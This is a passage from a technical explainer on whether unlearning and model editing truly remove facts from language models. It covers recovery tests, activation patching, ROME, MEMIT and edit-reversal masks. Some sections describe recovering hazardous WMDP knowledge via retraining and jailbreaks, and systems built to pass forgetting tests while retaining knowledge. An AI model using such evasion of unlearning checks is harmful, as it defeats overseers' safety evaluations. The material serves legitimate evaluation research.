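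How well a linear map works also depends on the fact. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found that a linear map agreed with the model OLMo-3-7B on 87.5% of capital cities but only 7.5% of people's fathers. Across 28 relations, linear maps worked better when the answers ranked higher in a readout of what the model was ready to output after a neutral phrase such as "France is known for", with a correlation of 0.74. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) links linear decoding to how often the subject and the answer occur together in the training text. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, found that linear decoding also varies with the model, the layer and the phrasing of the relation. A linear probe is therefore most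 likely to miss obscure facts, even when the model can recall them.

### How the two accounts fit together

Rohweder and colleagues suggest that both accounts could hold in pretrained models. The lookup stage may work as an associative memory, and the geometric account would then describe the subject vector it produces. The probe results are consistent with this. For people, the average score rose from 0.44 at the embeddings to 0.69 at the best layer, which was usually in the second half of the network. Hernandez and colleagues likewise found that their formula worked much better on a subject's vector in a middle layer than on its original embedding.

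A language model also can't keep everything in its embedding table, because most names take several tokens. "Michael Jordan", for example, has no row of its own. The arrangement is part of the weights in the one-layer models, but in a large model much of it consists of activations, and the weights that produce them may still work as a lookup.

The experiments so far can't settle how much of each kind of memory a large model uses. The swap test and the comparison with frozen embeddings used artificial tasks, and Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence from pretrained models is only correlational. The edits by Hernandez and colleagues provide causal evidence from a real model that later layers read attributes from the subject's vector, but they don't show how earlier layers put the attributes there.

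### What a geometric memory means for removal

If an MLP only selects which fact to retrieve, changing it impairs retrieval but leaves the facts in place. In the one-layer models, breaking the selector for birthplaces would make the model fail on everyone's birthplace, while a linear readout could still find each one in the subject embeddings. Retraining the selector on some people's birthplaces would probably restore access to all the others. Ravfogel and colleagues did not run this experiment, but their swap test makes this result likely because the same selector worked for facts it had not been trained on.

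Editing the subject's vector is more promising, at least for unrelated facts. In the theorem's construction, replacing one block of a subject's embedding with zeros would remove one fact without affecting any other. In the trained models, the researchers could change one answer and leave the rest mostly intact. The equivalent in a large model would be to change the early layers that write the attribute into the subject's vector.

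Connected facts are harder to remove. Knowledge-graph embeddings, which search and recommendation systems use, store facts purely as geometry. In one common type, TransE, each entity and relation has a vector, and the system treats a fact as true if the subject's vector plus the relation's vector is close to the answer's vector. For example, France plus "capital" should be close to Paris. To remove this fact, an unlearning method moves the vectors for France and Paris, which also disturbs every other fact about them. In *When Forgotten Facts Return*, Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) continued training such embeddings on true facts that did not include the deleted ones. This training repaired the disturbed facts by moving the entities' vectors back, which also restored the deleted facts.

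A store that has never contained a fact may also come to infer it from related facts. Fazel and colleagues therefore gave the same continued training to a reference model retrained without the deleted facts, and counted only recovery beyond that model's. After deletion with one method, GraphDPO, the store at first ranked the deleted facts nearly as low as the reference model did. Continued training then restored about as much as GraphDPO had removed, not counting the reference model's own recovery. Fazel and colleagues' own method accounts for this later recovery in determining how to move the entities. Its excess recovery was 46–63% lower than the strongest existing method's on one dataset and 50–82% lower on another. These stores are far simpler than language models, but the same problem could arise wherever facts share vectors that later training adjusts.

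Language models can also infer deleted facts by ordinary reasoning. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning superficial if the target fact still follows from facts the model keeps. The example in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) is again the capital of France, which a model could infer from the location of the Élysée Palace. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B with facts about characters in the Harry Potter novels. A model may lose the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but keep the fact that they have the same parents. When the researchers removed only the target facts, those facts could often still be inferred.

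Their remedy is to search the model for chains of facts that support the target, then delete the smallest set that breaks every chain, weighting each fact by the model's confidence in it. Removing all the supporting facts damaged the model's other knowledge much more. However, the search can miss chains, and it covers only inferences that someone can write out as a series of facts.

A model could reason this way even if it kept each fact in a separate entry of a lookup table. With geometric storage, it can also arrive at a fact more directly. In the Colosseum example, the score for Italy came from the positions of the vectors, so there was no chain of reasoning to interrupt. Moving the vectors to lower that score can damage other facts, a risk that *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) examines for model editing.

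## How to test whether a fact is removed or only suppressed

A model can give a wrong answer while still ranking the right one near the top, as small models did in a study by Ravfogel and colleagues. Its top answer alone therefore does not show whether it has lost the fact, so researchers have developed tests in which they try to recover the answer or look for it inside the network.

### Why a wrong answer proves little

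Language models often fail to produce facts they have stored, even when nobody has tried to make them forget. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) measured how often this happens in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The paper calls a fact encoded if the model can reproduce it in a setting that resembles its training data. The model reads the article up to the point where the answer appears, then either continues the text or answers a question about the fact. It responds eight times to each task, and the fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses are correct for at least one task.

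The standard for knowing a fact is higher. The model must pass the same threshold on all four questions without the article. Two questions give the subject and require the answer, and the other two do the reverse.

Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly, and 11–12% even when they could reason before answering. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded after one success but doesn't count as known if there is one failure out of four. But failures were also more common for facts from less-read pages. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-read fifth of pages and could directly recall 84.6% of those. For the least-read fifth, it had encoded 94.5% and could directly recall 63.3% of those. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded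 facts they could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

"Encoded" here describes how a model behaves, not what its weights store. A model may use a long passage to infer an answer it never memorised, and a model that fails both tasks may still store the fact.

Some stored answers are much harder to elicit. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models with seven to nine billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then used other questions to train a linear probe that scores candidate answers using the model's activations. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scored higher. Knowledge measured with the probe was on average 40% higher than with the best score based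 on the model's output probabilities.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 samples. For example, when asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost none, but the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first. (BMW makes an engine called the B58.) Gekhman and colleagues had to add such answers to the list of candidates, so the probe shows that the model's activations distinguish the right answer from wrong ones. Someone using the probe to extract an answer would first need a list that contained it.

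A model that gets a fact wrong can sometimes produce the right answer after a small hint. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 16 open models by supplying the first token of the right answer and letting the model finish. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. But the hint can also help a model guess, just as someone told that an Olympic host city starts with "P" can guess Paris. To check for this, the researchers also gave four of the models wrong first tokens, matched to the right ones by type of answer and by the probability the model had assigned them. The models continued more confidently from the right token than from the wrong one in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The recovered answers therefore came partly from the hint and partly from what the model had stored.

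Wrong answers are even weaker evidence of removal after unlearning, because the method may have trained the model to give them. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested two unlearning methods on WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama 3 8B answered 71% of the biology questions correctly before unlearning and 3% after one of the methods, LLMU. Guessing would give 25%. The unlearned model had stopped answering most questions, but it was right on 59% of the few it did answer. Translating the questions raised its overall score to 37%. After the unlearned model was trained further on ordinary web text, with no attempt to teach it biology, it scored 73%.

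### Retraining on part of the forget set

A model retrained on the facts it was supposed to lose may answer correctly only because it has learned them again. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by splitting the facts to be unlearned into two independent parts, T and V. Knowing when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, for example, does not help anyone work out when Pac-Man came out. They apply the unlearning method to both parts, then retrain the model on T alone and test it on V. If the model now answers questions in V correctly, the answers must still have been in its weights after unlearning, because T could not have supplied them.

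The test depends on retraining to undo any general tendency that keeps the model from answering. If unlearning has taught a model to avoid giving any dates of historical events, retraining it on some of those dates should make it give the others again.

Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B. They used three sets of facts from its original training: the years of 20th-century events, general academic questions, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. For each set, T had 628 questions and V had 157. Besides RMU, they tried gradient difference, which raises the model's loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, and training the model on random incorrect answers. All three methods used plain text, while the retraining and the final test used multiple-choice questions, so the model could not pass just by recalling the wording it had seen during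 unlearning.

Their measure of success for the attacker is

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T)

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the format can improve its score too. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method when unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. Accuracy on the forgotten years remained high after retraining even when RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy on the retain set to 25%.

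Even complete removal would leave a recovery rate above zero, because a model that had lost all the knowledge would still get about 25% of four-option questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 90%, the recovery rate would be about 28% (25/90). Guessing also makes a recovery rate of 88% slightly overstate the share of knowledge that survived. If the original model again scored 90%, the unlearned model would score 79% and keep about 83% of the original's lead over guessing.

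Deeb and Roger also checked that the test can detect knowledge that is still in the model. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning on only the second half, so the facts stayed in the first. They had the model keep other people's birthdays so that the hiding was selective. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

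The test can still miss suppressed facts. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, undoing this for the facts in T might not restore those in V. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which nobody can divide into independent facts. The results cover only the methods and settings Deeb and Roger tried. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) attributes the high recovery to the 5% loss they allowed on the retain set. In its own experiments, unlearning that caused no such disruption survived later fine-tuning, while a disruption of only 0.1% could make unlearning reversible.

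### Why facts taught by fine-tuning mislead

Many studies of unlearning use invented facts, because researchers can be certain the model did not already know them. The researchers teach the facts to a finished model by fine-tuning, then try to remove them by unlearning. When Deeb and Roger did this with random birthdays, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods, which is close to what guessing would give.

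They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes to a model, which are easy to reverse. The birthdays may therefore have been removed, but that is no reason to expect the same of facts learned in pretraining, where a fact can appear in thousands of texts and in connection with many others. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports a similar difference in two models that process images and text. Performance on fine-tuned knowledge about invented people and landmarks dropped sharply within one pass through the forget set, while knowledge of real ones decayed much more slowly.

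The outcome also depends on details of the data. The test recovered the facts with an earlier version of the birthday set, which accidentally listed a few names more than once, with different years. After Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, the test no longer recovered the facts.

### Patching activations between models

Unlike retraining, activation patching tests whether a model's activations still contain the answer without changing its weights. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) use it to compute an Unlearning Depth Score in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. Their method uses three models: the full model, trained on all the data; a reference model, trained without the forget set; and the unlearned model. All three receive the same question and answer as input.

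In the first stage, the researchers take the reference model's vectors at one layer, at the positions where the model predicts the answer, and put them into the full model. They record how far the average log-probability of the answer's tokens falls. A large fall, Δ₁, means that the full model's own vectors at that layer contained something about the answer that the reference model lacks. The score uses only layers where Δ₁ is above 0.05. In the second stage they do the same with the unlearned model's vectors and call the fall Δ₂. If those vectors contain as little about the answer as the reference model's, Δ₂ will be as large as Δ₁. If they still contain all of it, Δ₂ will be near zero. The score for one example is

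UDS = Σₗ Δ₁(l) · clip(Δ₂(l)/Δ₁(l)) / Σₗ Δ₁(l)

where l runs over the selected layers and clip limits each ratio to between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means that the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that no more of it is left than in the reference model. The model's overall score is the average over examples.

In one example, the answer was that an author writes "historical fiction", and unlearning had trained the model to prefer "I don't know". At layer 13, the reference model's vectors lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.299 and the unlearned model's vectors lowered it by 0.299, a ratio of 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.209, so most of the knowledge remained. A similar score based on the logit lens was 0.801, which would suggest that most of it was gone. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning can distort the vectors so that the unembedding matrix no longer decodes them correctly,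 while the later layers of the full model can still decode them.

They validated the score on small Llama models and on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Given one model trained with the forget set and one trained without it, the score put them in the right order 97.1% of the time, the best result among 20 measures. A threshold of 0.77 best separated the two groups. They then scored 150 unlearned models, produced by eight methods with various settings. The table gives the score of each method's best version, which they chose by other measures of forgetting, privacy and general ability.

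| Method | What it trains the model to do on the forget set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Imitate its earlier output with the right token's score lowered | 0.871 |
| AltPO | Prefer a plausible alternative answer | 0.816 |
| SimNPO | Avoid the original answer (a simplified form of NPO) | 0.739 |
| IdkDPO | Prefer "I don't know" to the original answer | 0.686 |
| RMU | Produce disrupted activations | 0.667 |
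| NPO | Avoid the original answer | 0.619 |
| GradDiff | Have a higher loss (gradient difference) | 0.515 |
| IdkNLL | Answer "I don't know" | 0.251 |

Only two of the eight are above 0.77. An average can also hide large differences between facts. In one model trained to answer "I don't know", the score was 0.624 for yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 for every other type, including names and book titles.

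A high score is weaker evidence than a low one. Lee and colleagues replace vectors only at the positions where the model predicts the answer, so the score depends on what information has reached those positions. If unlearning only stopped attention from moving the answer there, the score could be close to 1 even though the fact is still in the weights. The facts in TOFU also came from fine-tuning, so the same methods may do worse on knowledge from pretraining.

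### Probes and relearning speed

A linear probe is easier to run than patching, but its failure to find a fact is only weak evidence that the fact is gone. Jailbreaks recovered knowledge from RMU models even though probes had failed to find it. When a probe does succeed, it may be detecting only a general association rather than the fact itself.

Relearning speed is the number of training steps or examples that an unlearned model needs before it can answer again. Fast relearning suggests that the knowledge was still there, but Deeb and Roger point out that researchers seldom have a baseline for judging whether relearning is too fast. Slow relearning is also inconclusive, because some methods make a model hard to fine-tune without removing any knowledge. Deeb and Roger tried their own test on a model protected by one such method, RepNoise. After searching more widely for suitable training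 settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

### What success and failure show

If a test recovers a fact that the test itself could not have supplied, the knowledge was still in the model. A failed test doesn't show that the fact was removed, because another method might still recover it. The mutual-information standard covers every possible recovery method, but an experiment tries only one or a few, so its result is a lower bound on what the best method would recover.

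Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, show that passing an unlearning test doesn't establish that a model has forgotten. They taught invented facts to small models from five families, then produced 820 unlearned versions. Their test compares how well a model predicts paraphrases of the facts it was meant to forget with how well it predicts similar facts it never learned. The test found retained knowledge in 498 versions and passed the other 322. Only 28% of those that passed were clearly about as close to the never-learned level as independently retrained models are to one another. Yang and Yeung therefore interpret a pass as "not demonstrably retaining".

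They also built models designed to pass the tests without losing the stored knowledge. These models subtract a fixed amount from the output scores of the answers that were supposed to be forgotten. In 12 of 45 cases, the model passed every test that doesn't involve further training.

### Why a reference model is needed

It is hard to tell whether a test supplied the answer without trying the test on a model that never had the knowledge. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the invented birthdays and retrained it on the ones in T. It scored at most 31.2% on V, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so T gave away little about V.

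Other datasets work less well for this test. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on some multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors. Its accuracy improved significantly on other TOFU questions it had never seen, evidently because the invented questions share patterns. A researcher who ran the same procedure on an unlearned model might mistake this improvement for recovered knowledge.

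Even a prompt could in principle supply the answers. Feng and colleagues examined an earlier attack that placed an optimised string of 100 tokens before each question and reached about 55% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. They estimate that specifying that many correct answers takes about 1,430 bits, and that 100 tokens can hold about 1,500. The string could therefore have held the answers, but the estimate doesn't show that it did. The attack optimised the string on fewer than ten questions, so any answers it held to the others could only have come from the models used in the optimisation. The researchers recommend that tests add as little information as possible.

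Relearning tests need a reference model for the same reason. In experiments with small image classifiers, *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) compares a network trained on all ten handwritten digits with one retrained without one of them. The retrained network never recognised the missing digit. After the researcher refitted only the last layer on all ten digits, it recognised that digit 95.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% for the original network after the same refitting. The features it had learned from the other nine digits were enough to recognise the missing one. Without this comparison, a score of 95.3% from an unlearned network would look like proof that unlearning had failed.

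*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) distinguishes two ways to evaluate an unlearned model. Comparing it with the original measures how much unlearning changed it, while comparing it with models retrained without the data tests whether the change is consistent with never having seen that data. The second comparison needs several retrained models because training involves chance. When Yang and Yeung repeated the retraining, the loss on individual facts typically varied by up to 0.93 nats (a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability). An unlearned model whose loss differs from one retrained model's by less than this may be no different from another retrained model.

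Matching a reference model's outputs does not prove that a fact has been removed. Yang and Yeung found unlearned models that came close to the reference on the wordings used in training but predicted paraphrases of the forgotten facts much too well, by 2.82 nats on average, or a factor of about 17 in probability. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) describes a more extreme case, a system that drafts every answer with the original model and discards any draft to which an unlearned model assigns a much lower probability than the original does. The system gets the same forgetting scores as a retrained model, even though it still runs the original model with all its knowledge.

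For hazardous knowledge in a large model, there is usually no reference model that never learned the facts. Lee and colleagues found that they could drop the first stage of their score and still rank the 150 models in almost the same order, but the score then no longer shows how close any one model is to never having learned the facts. Invented facts make a reference easy to obtain, but they are also the facts that unlearning removes most easily. Deeb and Roger's test on real facts relies instead on T and V being independent. They checked this for the birthdays with a model that had never learned them, but could not do the same for the real facts because Llama 3 had already learned those in pretraining.

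## What happens to the old fact when a model is edited

Model editing is a small, targeted change to a model's weights, meant to replace one answer with another, such as placing the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. The best-known methods calculate the change from a formula, so researchers can trace its effect on the old answer and compare that with test results from edited models.

### Writing one fact into one layer

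Causal tracing by Meng and colleagues had suggested that middle MLP layers are central to recall, and they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test this. If those layers store facts, writing a new association into one of them should change the model's answer. ROME treats the layer's last matrix, W, as a linear associative memory, with the hidden activations as keys and the layer's outputs as values.

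To move the Louvre, one first computes a key k*, the hidden activations at the last token of "Louvre". These vary with the preceding text, so ROME averages them over 50 short random openings. The next step is to find a value v*. Gradient descent adjusts the layer's output at that token, leaving the weights alone, until the model answers "Rome". The objective also keeps the model's continuations of "Louvre is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats the Louvre as a museum. The last step writes the pair into the matrix:

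Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Λ is the difference between the desired and the current output, scaled so that Ŵk* equals v*. C is the covariance of the layer's keys, computed without subtracting their mean. Nobody knows which keys the layer has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from hidden activations on Wikipedia text.

Any other key k receives part of the same change:

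Ŵk − Wk = (v* − Wk*) · (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

C keeps this side effect small. Suppose a layer had only two hidden neurons. The first has an activation of 1 for every subject, and the second has an activation of 1 for a quarter of them, including the Louvre, and 0 for the rest. The Louvre's key is then (1, 1), and most other subjects have the key (1, 0). Those subjects would receive half of the change without C, but they receive none with it, because the update responds only to the second neuron. Other subjects with the key (1, 1) would still receive the full change. Setting v* to zero turns the formula into the deletion derived earlier for an MLP's last matrix.

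ROME therefore overwrites the edited layer's old output for k*. But the search for v* rewards only the new answer, so the vector it finds may still contain some of the old one, as long as "Rome" scores higher than "Paris". All the other layers keep their weights, including any that add "Paris" to the Louvre's representation.

### Spreading many edits over several layers

ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced its successor, MEMIT, which can edit thousands at once. In GPT-J, MEMIT changes the MLPs in layers 3 to 8. For each fact, gradient descent finds a vector δ that produces the new answer when added to the subject's vector after layer 8. MEMIT then changes the layers in order so that together they add δ. Layer 3 adds a sixth of it, layer 4 adds a fifth of what remains, and so on, until layer 8 adds the rest.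 Changing one layer alters the inputs to the next, so MEMIT recomputes the activations after each change.

Within a layer, the update for all the facts together is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the edited facts, and the columns of R are the desired changes in output. C₀ is the covariance of the existing keys, multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect them. ROME makes the matrix return v* exactly, whereas MEMIT allows small errors on both old and new associations and minimises their total.

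The target for each subject is h + δ, and h already contains the attributes the model has retrieved. The procedure does not require δ to cancel the old answer.

### How the first studies measured success

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". They counted an edit as effective if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and repeated the comparison with paraphrased prompts. They also checked whether the model still preferred the old answer for similar subjects where it is true. The table gives the percentage of cases that met each condition. The ROME results for GPT-2 XL are for single edits, while the last two rows show GPT-J after 10,000 edits.

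| Model | New answer preferred | New answer preferred, paraphrased prompt | Old answer preferred for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

The edits changed more than one phrase. After the edit about Pierre Curie, GPT-2 XL wrote that he "was known for inventing the first vaccine". At the time, these results strongly supported the view that MLPs store facts as key-value pairs.

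Later work found problems that these measures miss. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that models edited many times in sequence gradually lost earlier edits and other abilities before collapsing. The gradual phase lasted much longer with MEMIT than with ROME. The measures also compare only two probabilities, so an edit can score perfectly even when the old answer is almost as likely as the new one. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied edited models that did almost perfectly on conventional tests but went back to the old answer when given adversarial prompts.

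### Facts that should change too

An edit that moves Lionel Messi from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami should also change the league he plays in and the country he lives in. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ROME, MEMIT and a third method, MEND, produce such changes. Four of its six criteria concern facts that should change with the edit, such as its logical consequences and the same fact under another name for the subject. The other two concern facts that should stay the same. The evaluation included only successful edits and related facts the model knew beforehand.

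Average accuracy was between 38% and 66%, depending on the model, the method and the facts. Edited models were at least 86.8% accurate when the subject was called by another name, but much less reliable on the logical consequences of the new fact. On these, GPT-J edited with ROME scored 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, which have more connections to other facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than editing the weights. With LLaMA, it was 29 percentage points more accurate than ROME on average.

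Editing can also damage facts unrelated to the edit. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, researchers trained a two-layer transformer on 2,048 invented entities arranged in three separate circles. The model had to learn which entities were one to four places away in each direction. It recalled 94–99% of these facts, and its internal vectors formed rings that matched the circles.

The researchers then used ROME to give an entity a false neighbour. Accuracy on a circle that the edit was supposed to preserve fell by 1.9 percentage points when the false neighbour was one place from the true one, and by 66.7 points when it was two places away. The rings became more distorted as the distance grew. Even correcting facts that the model had learned wrongly lowered accuracy by about 22 points, and the loss after these edits correlated closely with the distortion (r² = 0.905).

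They saw a milder version in Llama 3 8B. After 36 MEMIT edits to the order of the months, the model's ring of months was distorted and it scored lower on a reasoning test. Both effects grew with the size of the error. The researchers regard this as strong evidence, but not proof, that the distortion causes the damage.

If facts are stored in the arrangement of representations, an edit that changes the model's answer may not leave the old facts intact. However, the study measured how often the model answered correctly and did not try to recover the lost facts, so some may still be stored but inaccessible.

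### One mask for thousands of edits

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) propose that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts without overwriting them, and that all their edits depend on the same small set of weights. To find these weights, the researchers trained a mask, a table of zeros and ones with the same shape as the edited matrix. Multiplying the matrix by the mask, entry by entry, keeps the weights where the mask has a one and sets the rest to zero.

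They made 3,000 separate ROME edits from ten relations and trained a single mask on all of them. The training objective favoured masks that made the old answer more probable than the new one, and penalised removing more than 10% of the weights or changing the model's other behaviour. They then tested the mask on 1,700 other edits from the same relations. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once, trained a mask for one of the edited layers, and tested it on another 1,000 edits.

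The table shows the results on the test edits. The last column shows how often the edited model's top prediction matched the unedited model's.

| Method | Model | Weights removed from the layer | Old answer preferred again | Same top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
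| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Before masking, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7.2% of cases. The mask also repaired some of the damage ROME had done to GPT-2 XL. Editing had raised perplexity on ordinary text from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7.

In a second experiment, Holmov and colleagues applied the mask while ROME was making new edits. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%, across all types of relation. They conclude that ROME needs the masked weights and can't easily work around them.

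To see how the edits take effect, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer added to the answer's score in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP added 4.55 to the new answer's score, compared with 0.13 for the old answer in the unedited model. Attention in later layers then added much more than usual. In LLaMA, the edited layer changed less, but attention contributions rose sharply in layers 19 to 21. Later MLPs behaved much as they had before the edit, and the mask removed the excess attention contributions. They therefore argue that an edit works by drawing excessive attention to the new answer, which keeps the model from retrieving the old one.

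### Was the old fact ever overwritten?

The mask was complete before the researchers applied it to the test edits, so it can't have supplied the old answer for each new subject. Some of that information must still have been in the edited models. How much is hard to tell, because the main score only measures which of two answers is more probable, and a model that had no information about the subject might still be right about half the time. The mask could also have scored higher by favouring answers that were often the old ones in training, since the test edits involved the same relations.

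In a better test, on ten relations it had not been trained on, the mask restored the preference for the old answer in 77% of cases in GPT-2 XL but only 59% in LLaMA. The GPT-2 XL figure is about as high as one could expect, because the unedited model preferred the true answer in only about 78% of CounterFact cases. The LLaMA figure is much closer to the 50% expected by chance.

Many of the old answers also had low probabilities before editing. Their average probability in unedited GPT-2 XL was 0.045, so the model's top prediction was probably often another word. In those cases, restoring the top prediction would not restore the fact. In LLaMA, even the new answers had an average probability of 0.0002 after editing, so the LLaMA scores mostly compare two answers that the model was very unlikely to give.

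A method that involves no training gives stronger evidence that old answers survive. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, used singular value decomposition to split the edited matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered by size. In GPT-2 XL, the largest one pointed in almost the same direction as ROME's update. They deleted up to 15 of the largest, without using the original weights or any information about the edit. At the best setting, the model's next word matched that of the unedited model for 94% of edits in GPT-2 XL, about 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5. The procedure used no old answers, so any fact it recovered was still in the model. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, also recovered pre-edit answers from edited models without changing their weights.

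These results show that the model as a whole often keeps the old answer, but they don't show that the edited layer keeps it. Each zero in the mask removes both the original weight and ROME's change to it, so the mask can't restore the original matrix. The old answer must come from the rest of that matrix or from other layers and attention heads, which is plausible because a fact can reach the output by several routes.

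The evidence on attention is weaker. Holmov and colleagues measured what attention adds to an answer's score, which depends both on how strongly a head attends to a position and on the information there. If an edit puts a very strong signal for "Rome" into the Louvre's representation, a head will pass on more of that signal even if it attends to the Louvre as before. Attention may also change, since earlier work they cite found excessive attention to edited subjects. But masking the edited weights removes the signal at its source, so this test can't distinguish whether the stronger signal or a change in attention made the edit succeed. Keeping the edit while fixing attention at its original pattern would separate the two.

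The fall from 98% to 38% also has a simpler explanation. ROME's formula assumes that every entry of the matrix can change, so if the mask then sets some entries to zero, the matrix no longer returns v*. A method that accounted for the mask might find another solution, and 38% of the edits succeeded even without such a method.

The mask may therefore have located the weights that carry the strong signals typical of these edits, rather than a mechanism that suppresses old knowledge. All the ROME edits to a model change the same layer, use the same C, and find v* in the same way, so the edits probably share features. In GPT-2 XL, the mask concentrated on a few of the layer's output dimensions and removed 74.6% of the weights in one of them. A random mask of the same size would have been a useful control. In a related comparison, zeroing the 30% of weights that ROME had changed most reversed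 more than 90% of edits. On this reading, an edit adds a strong signal that competes with the old answer, and removing that signal lets the remaining routes determine the output again.

Suppression also doesn't fully explain the missing ripple effects, although Holmov and colleagues suggest it does. If it did, an edited model should mostly give the old answers to related questions. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures per model after ROME edits and found that the models gave the old answer in only 20.5–27% of them. In the rest, they avoided answering, gave a different wrong answer or produced unrelated text. An edit can therefore leave the old fact recoverable and still disrupt the model's answers about related facts.

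### Replacing the whole fact store

Old facts may survive an edit because it only adds to the existing weights. An alternative is to replace those weights completely. Garcia and colleagues tried this with a one-layer transformer that completes sentences about books and their authors. They trained an MLP to store the facts, froze it, and trained the rest of the transformer around it. To change some of the facts, they trained a new MLP on the revised list and replaced the old one with it, without adjusting anything else.

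With 10% of the facts changed, this method, MLP swapping, scored 0.999 on a measure that combines performance on edited facts, unedited facts and paraphrased prompts. The best existing method, AlphaEdit, scored 0.550. Perplexity on words that weren't part of a fact rose by only 2%.

The new MLP is never trained on the old answers, so it has nothing to suppress. This makes swapping much closer to removal than ROME or MEMIT. It still doesn't guarantee removal, because the rest of the transformer was trained alongside the old MLP and could hold traces of its facts. The score measures only the model's answers, so it would not reveal those traces.

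The method works because the researchers decided in advance that one MLP would store the facts, and had a full list of them. In a pretrained model, however, facts are spread over many MLP layers that build on one another's results, and attention may store some as well. The same MLPs also process grammar and everything else the model has learned. A replacement for them would have to reproduce all of that, along with every fact worth keeping, and nobody has a list of what those layers contain.

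## What unlearning changes inside a model

Unlike ROME and MEMIT, most unlearning methods aren't based on a theory of where a model stores a fact. They train the model further on a new loss (the number that training lowers), and the weights that lower this loss most easily change the most. The effect on a fact therefore depends on what the loss measures.

### What the losses reward

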